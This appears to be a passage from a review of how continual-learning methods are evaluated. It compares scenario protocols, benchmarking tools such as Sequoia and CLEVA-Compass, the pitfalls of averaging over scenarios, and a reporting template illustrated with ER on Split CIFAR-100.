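In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal want a paper to either meet all five of their conditions for a test or state which ones it does not meet. They accept that researchers sometimes have good reasons to drop a condition. For example, a system designed for fast adaptation may receive task labels at test time, and a robot trained in a simulator can easily revisit old tasks. They are strictest about separate output heads, which a paper should mention prominently because such heads make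 the test much easier. A paper that tests a method once and declares the missing conditions would meet their standard.

Van de Ven and colleagues want researchers to name the scenario and, in domain-incremental work, to state what information the learner has during training. They ran most of their own methods in all three scenarios but do not require others to do the same.

Cossu and colleagues ask for additional tests that use streams in which classes return, but they explicitly reject a "complete dismissal" of class-incremental tests. They argue that class-incremental tests lead researchers to focus on forgetting and neglect other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn new things faster.

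Filat and colleagues want researchers to treat the division of a stream into tasks as a "first-class evaluation variable", which means varying it deliberately instead of fixing it during data preparation. They offer no procedure for choosing the best division.

Korte and colleagues ask papers to report how varied the data are, in what order they arrive, how similar the tasks are, and how the data change. They argue that the order affects both the test and the learner being tested, so two studies that train the same method on the same tasks in a different order are evaluating two different learners. They also cite Jhajj and Lin, who divided a knowledge graph (a network of facts) into tasks and measured about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting when they grouped the facts by type of relation than when they grouped them at random. Jhajj and Lin also recommend that papers state how they divided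 the data.

Fewer papers explicitly call for results under several protocols. In *Sequoia*, Normandin, Golemo and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers usually study a method in only a few of the available settings, so it is hard to tell whether it will work outside the setting it was designed for. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* proposes that experimenters vary the number of trainable layers as a separate factor. Li and colleagues added a single-pass test, a common memory budget and tasks with mixed classes to the standard tests in their library, because the usual tests implicitly assume repeated access to each task's data, unregulated memory and tasks whose classes resemble each other.

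Some newer benchmarks include more than one protocol. MLLM-CL, which Hou and colleagues list in their survey, is for models that handle both images and text. One set of its tests changes the domain, and another requires the model to acquire new abilities.

### Software and reporting tools

Normandin and colleagues built software, also called Sequoia, to make such comparisons easier. It arranges settings in a hierarchy by their assumptions. The most general setting is a stream that can change gradually and gives the learner no task information. The next assumes that changes between tasks are sharp. If the learner can also observe the boundaries, the setting covers class- and domain-incremental learning, and if it receives the task identity as well, the setting is task-incremental. Two further settings remove the changes over time, leaving ordinary training on one task or several. Each of these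 six settings exists for both supervised and reinforcement learning, making 12 in total.

Once a researcher has written a method for one setting, the software can run it in that setting and in any setting that adds assumptions. For example, a method written for class-incremental learning can also run in a task-incremental test, but the reverse isn't possible if the method needs the task label, because a class-incremental test doesn't provide it.

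A comparison can be unfair even when every method runs. Sequoia can also run methods from Avalanche, a library of standard benchmarks and ready-made methods. In the task-incremental tests, Normandin and colleagues found that some of the Avalanche methods scored below chance because they ignored the task label and could choose classes from other tasks. On Split MNIST, for example, such a network might label a 0 as a 7, while a blind guess between 0 and 1 would be right half the time. These low scores result from not restricting the answers to the current task's classes and are no evidence that the network forgot how to tell 0 from 1.

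Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) argue in *CLEVA-Compass* that different applications justify different tests, so it is a mistake to look for one correct list of conditions. They instead propose a standard diagram that shows what each study did. Its centre marks features of the set-up, such as whether the method stores old examples, sees each example once, or may encounter unknown classes. Its outer ring marks which of 15 measures the study reported, including task order, stored data, memory, computing time and forgetting.

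They filled in the diagram for five methods, all tested on similar image datasets. FedWeIT was designed for training spread over many devices, so it is meant to reduce communication as well as memory use. OSAKA learns online and may encounter unknown classes during the test. A table that ranked the five methods by forgetting alone would leave out these differences.

Mundt and colleagues warn that a fully marked diagram does not mean a method is better. Storing old examples, for instance, is an advantage in some applications and a drawback in others. They also want the diagram to record only what researchers have tested. Surveys had described several methods as potentially "task agnostic" without evidence, and later experiments showed that some of them failed once the task labels were removed.

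Sequoia makes it easier to run more tests, and the diagram helps readers decide whether existing results are comparable. Neither tool determines which protocols a paper should include.

### What an average over scenarios hides

The 2022 scores on Split CIFAR-100 show what reporting several protocols adds and why it matters how researchers combine the results. The table below puts the three scenarios on one scale, where 0 is the lower target, 1 is the upper target, and each method's score is the share of the distance between them that it covers. The first four columns use plain sequential training as the lower target in all three scenarios. The last two use separate networks instead in the task-incremental scenario, the only one where separate networks can run. The averages come from unrounded scores.

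| Method | Task | Domain | Class | Average | Task, separate networks as lower target | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| LwF | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| ER | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.21 | 0.41 |

EWC does well in one scenario and fails almost completely in another, but its first average of 0.33 makes it look mediocre throughout. LwF's average of 0.60 similarly hides that it nearly matches joint training when the task label is available and covers less than half the distance to it when the label is not. The average also puts ER well ahead of LwF, although LwF is better for someone who has reliable task labels.

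A plain average gives the three scenarios equal weight, but they rarely matter equally in an application. LwF overtakes ER once the task-incremental score gets more than about 71% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the domain- and class-incremental scores. The right weights depend on how often each situation will occur in use, so no experiment can determine them.

The choice of lower target has an even larger effect. With separate networks as the task-incremental lower target, ER's score drops from 0.86 to −0.21 but LwF's only from 0.99 to 0.90, so LwF now has the higher average even though the accuracies are unchanged. The distance between the targets shrinks from 17.35 percentage points to 1.95, so LwF's 2.16-point lead over ER in this scenario becomes a score difference of 1.11 instead of 0.12. This difference outweighs ER's advantage in the other two scenarios.

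The second average uses a fairer baseline, separate networks, but it magnifies chance differences because it divides by such a small distance. ER's negative score comes from a deficit of 0.40 points, about the size of the random variation between runs. A paper can avoid both problems by printing the accuracy for each scenario beside the lower and upper targets and leaving out the average.

### Applications that need only one protocol

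For someone choosing a method for a known application, one realistic test is more useful than three generic ones. Korte and colleagues give the example of a robot that loads dishwashers in one kitchen, which has a narrower range of experience than a model deployed across changing domains. A company that wants such a robot has no use for results on a growing list of animal species.

This objection holds for the company but not for most research papers, whose readers have different applications. It also holds only if the company knows its conditions in advance. An engineer who expects reliable task labels might choose EWC because it scored 0.86, then find that the labels are often missing. A second test without labels would have revealed this risk. One protocol can therefore be reasonable for a claim about one application, but a claim to reduce forgetting in general needs several.

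### The case for one shared test

If every paper used the same demanding test, readers could compare methods directly. *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning* (Hussain, Holla and colleagues, 2021) argues for such a unified standard. It requires four conditions to hold at once: the model learns several different tasks, receives no explicit task identifiers, can return to old training data only through a limited store, and keeps its memory and number of weights within a fixed limit.

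Hussain and colleagues support the second condition with an experiment on an existing benchmark of five text classification datasets with 38 classes. A pretrained BERT model with one output head for all the classes forgot each dataset soon after training on the next one began. With a separate head per dataset, it averaged 72.68%, close to the 73.7% of a model trained on all the datasets together. They conclude that nearly all the forgetting came from the design of the benchmark, in which training on one dataset pushed down the outputs for all the others.

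Hussain and colleagues remove the need for separate heads by turning every task into a judgement about whether a statement is true. The model might receive two sentences and the statement "This implies entailment", and it answers with the probability that the statement is true. Because the statement specifies the task, all tasks can share one output. This works for many kinds of language understanding, but they acknowledge that it doesn't work for writing text or retrieving documents.

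Their experiment also supports using more than one protocol. They could trace the forgetting to the output layer only because they ran the same data with shared and with separate heads. From the shared-head result alone, it would have looked as if the model had failed to retain what it had learned.

A single standard also requires agreement on what to test, and the proposals conflict. Farquhar and Gal use ten-way Split MNIST as the simplest test that meets all their conditions. Hussain and colleagues do not count a stream that only adds new classes as general lifelong learning, because the model is still performing one task. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026), on systems that learn to spot unusual data, accepts a test only if plain sequential training causes measurable forgetting on it. That rule could exclude the streams that Cossu and colleagues recommend, because returning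 classes reduce forgetting even without a special method.

Farquhar and Gal decline to propose a single benchmark because it might be too narrow. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that no benchmark in its field is ideal and that each covers different aspects, but it still considers a comprehensive standard worth building.

Shared tests do have advantages. Korte and colleagues credit the simple split benchmarks with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting, because they take little compute, are reproducible, and hold many factors fixed. A reasonable compromise is for each paper to report one common test, so that results remain comparable across papers, and to add others that vary the conditions most relevant to its claim.

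### Computing cost and selective reporting

Testing under extra protocols can take a lot of computation. Normandin and colleagues completed about 8,000 runs to demonstrate Sequoia, with up to 20 configurations for each combination of setting, method and dataset. The results in the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues required 990 runs, 680 on Split MNIST and 310 on Split CIFAR-100, excluding any used for tuning. This many runs is feasible with small image networks, but would not be for most groups working with large language models.

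However, some additional results don't need a new training run. Farquhar and Gal's masking experiment produced a second set of scores from already trained networks with almost no extra computation. Researchers can also use saved copies of one network to measure forgetting under several divisions of the stream, if the method ignores task boundaries in training.

More protocols also give researchers more chances to find one under which their method wins. Suppose five methods are equally good and chance alone decides which comes first in each test. A given method then has a 20% chance of winning a single test. Its chance of winning at least one of three independent tests is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and for 12 tests it is 93%. Results under related protocols are not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but the problem remains if a paper reports only the protocols under which its method wins.

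Restricting papers to one protocol does not solve this, because researchers can still choose which one to use. Filat and colleagues cite work by Dehghani and others on a "benchmark lottery", in which the choice of benchmarks determines which methods look best. A better safeguard is to fix the list of protocols before running experiments and report every result, including failures.

### Methods that cannot run everywhere

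Some methods need information or resources that a protocol does not provide. In the 2022 comparison, XdG could not run without a task label, and FROMP has no scores on Split CIFAR-100 because it required too much computation. Van de Ven and colleagues chose to test iCaRL in only one scenario.

These gaps mean different things in practice. A user without task labels must rule out XdG, but a user with a larger computer might still consider FROMP. iCaRL may work well outside the class-incremental scenario. Mundt and colleagues similarly note that a missing mark in their diagram can mean either that a method is unsuitable or that nobody has tried it. A paper should therefore give the reason for each gap.

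If a method can't be used in some scenarios, that is itself a result. It would be unfair to give XdG a score of zero in the class-incremental scenario, where it can't be used, but also unfair to leave out this restriction when comparing it with a method that works in all three scenarios.

### Whether to drop task-incremental tests

Critics of task-incremental tests argue that known task labels make the problem too easy, because a system can avoid forgetting by switching between separate models. Farquhar and Gal, Hussain and colleagues, and Normandin and colleagues all make versions of this argument.

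Van de Ven and colleagues would keep the tests but compare methods against a stronger baseline, a separate network for each task. The challenge is then to share knowledge between tasks, or to match the accuracy of separate networks with fewer resources. Both problems are still open, and the scenario occurs in real life, such as when someone learns several sports.

The argument against task-incremental tests is convincing for some datasets. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* requires a test that plain sequential training cannot solve but at least one strong reference method can, such as a separate expert for each task or training on all the data together. Task-incremental Split MNIST does badly on the first requirement, because Hsu and colleagues reached about 98% on it with plain gradient descent. On Split CIFAR-100, methods have more room to improve on sequential training,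 but less than two points to improve on separate networks. Task-incremental tests remain useful if the dataset lets methods gain from sharing knowledge between tasks and the paper measures that gain.

### A reporting template

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if papers described their protocols in the same way. The template below combines the critics' requests under eight headings and fills them in for ER on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison.

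Three of the headings need more detail than papers usually give. For computing time, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives every method in a benchmark the same budget at each stage of the stream, whether the method changes the model's weights or only its prompt. Researchers otherwise tend to test these two kinds of methods under different limits, which makes them hard to compare. For pretraining, papers should name the starting model and say how many of its layers continue to learn, because that number can change the ranking of methods. For tuning, van de Ven and Tolias object to choosing settings on data from every task. Cha and Cho recommend choosing them on a simulated stream that resembles the expected one, then testing the method with those settings on a stream built from a different dataset.

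| Heading | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | What the model receives and which answers it can give at test time | Class-incremental: image only, all 100 classes possible |
| Training-time information | Task identities, boundaries and number of tasks, and how the method uses them | Identities and boundaries available; the weight on replayed images depends on the number of tasks so far |
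| Division and order | Classes or time span per task, grouping rule, and order | Ten tasks of ten classes, grouped and ordered at random in each of ten runs |
| Repetition | Whether classes or domains return, and how often | No class returns after its task |
| Memory | Everything stored between tasks, in examples and in bytes | 100 images per class, about 31 MB for all 100 classes at one byte per colour value |
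| Compute | Training steps, examples per step, and any extra work | 5,000 steps per task, with 256 new images and, after the first task, 256 stored ones per step |
| Pretraining | Source of the starting weights, and which layers still learn | Five convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, then frozen |
| Tuning | Settings searched, and the data used to choose them | ER's loss weights follow a fixed rule; EWC's penalty strength came from a search that used the test images |
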